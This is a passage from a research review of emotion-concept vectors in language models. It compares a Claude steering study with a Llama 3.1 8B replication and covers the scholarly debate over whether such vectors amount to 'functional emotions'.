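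Both models are assistants, so the results don't bear on pretraining, and the researchers did no steering. They also found that the direction for valence changes from layer to layer, which raises the question of whether a steering vector from one layer would work at another. (Like the Claude study, this one treats each emotion as a straight direction, which is a reasonable approximation given the modest curvature that Choi and Weber found.)

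Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the study at full scale on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with all 205,200 stories. Given 12 scenarios that imply an emotion, the matching vector responded most in 9. In prompts where only a number changes, including the painkiller one, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction. The preference experiment went well until the steering:

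| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with preference, positive vector | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
| Correlation with preference, "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Elo change from steering, positive vector | +212 | −4.6 |
| Elo change from steering, "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between prediction and steering effect | 0.85 | −0.96 |

Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved Llama's preferences in the expected direction. Hong counts the correlation of −0.96 as a success, because the criterion depends only on the correlation's size, and takes it as confirmation of a strong causal structure. This seems more like a failed replication, because adding a pleasant emotion reportedly made activities more attractive to Claude but made them very slightly less attractive to Llama.

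Hong offers two explanations. Llama may react to positive vectors by rejecting unsafe activities more firmly, which would pull down the average for the steered group. An earlier run with fewer kinds of activity gave the expected signs, which lends this some support. Llama also has weaker preferences to begin with, so its Elo scores cover a narrower range. But this can explain only part of the difference, because the range is at most 3.6 times narrower, while the steering effects are about 50 or more times smaller.

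The choice of layers may matter more. Hong steered at one layer, two thirds of the way through the network. The Claude researchers steered across several middle layers and found little effect when they tested other layers. This difference could explain why Llama's preferences barely changed, but not why they shifted in the wrong direction. Steering Llama at each layer in turn would be an easy way to test this.

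### Whether to call them emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They say repeatedly that functional emotions don't imply subjective experience. They also concede that Claude has no body, that the vectors apply to fictional characters as readily as to Claude, and that they could probably use the same method to find vectors for hunger or physical soreness.

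Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even the qualified term is too strong. In their view, an emotion has two functions: it interprets a situation flexibly, and it then reorganises how the whole system processes information. They don't require it to involve consciousness or a body.

They give Claude partial credit on interpretation. They object that a single consistent vector for fear looks more like the meaning of the word "fear" than like fear itself, because brain studies find that instances of the same human emotion vary a great deal. But the consistency is partly a product of the method, because averaging 1,200 stories yields one direction for fear no matter how much the stories differ. To test the objection, researchers would have to measure how much the activations vary from one frightened character to the next.

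*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that the evidence concerns emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. This matters little for next-token prediction, because a model needs the concept of fear to predict what a frightened character does next but doesn't need to be frightened itself.

It is harder to say whether Claude's emotion vectors last long enough to resemble emotions. Goldenberg and Gross describe emotions as lasting longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood, while Claude's vectors can switch within a few tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that human emotions differ, since a sad person stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They suggest that persistence may be the wrong criterion for a system that can retrieve any earlier token when needed.

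In their objection about reorganisation, Goldenberg and Gross argue that an emotion vector can't narrow attention as fear does in people, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. The sequence of operations is fixed, but the network computes its attention weights from the activations, so adding a vector in one layer can change which earlier words the later layers draw on. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that some attention heads may attend to the option Claude prefers because of its valence. Researchers could measure whether the "afraid" vector concentrates attention on the threatening parts of a text by comparing the attention weights with and without the vector added.
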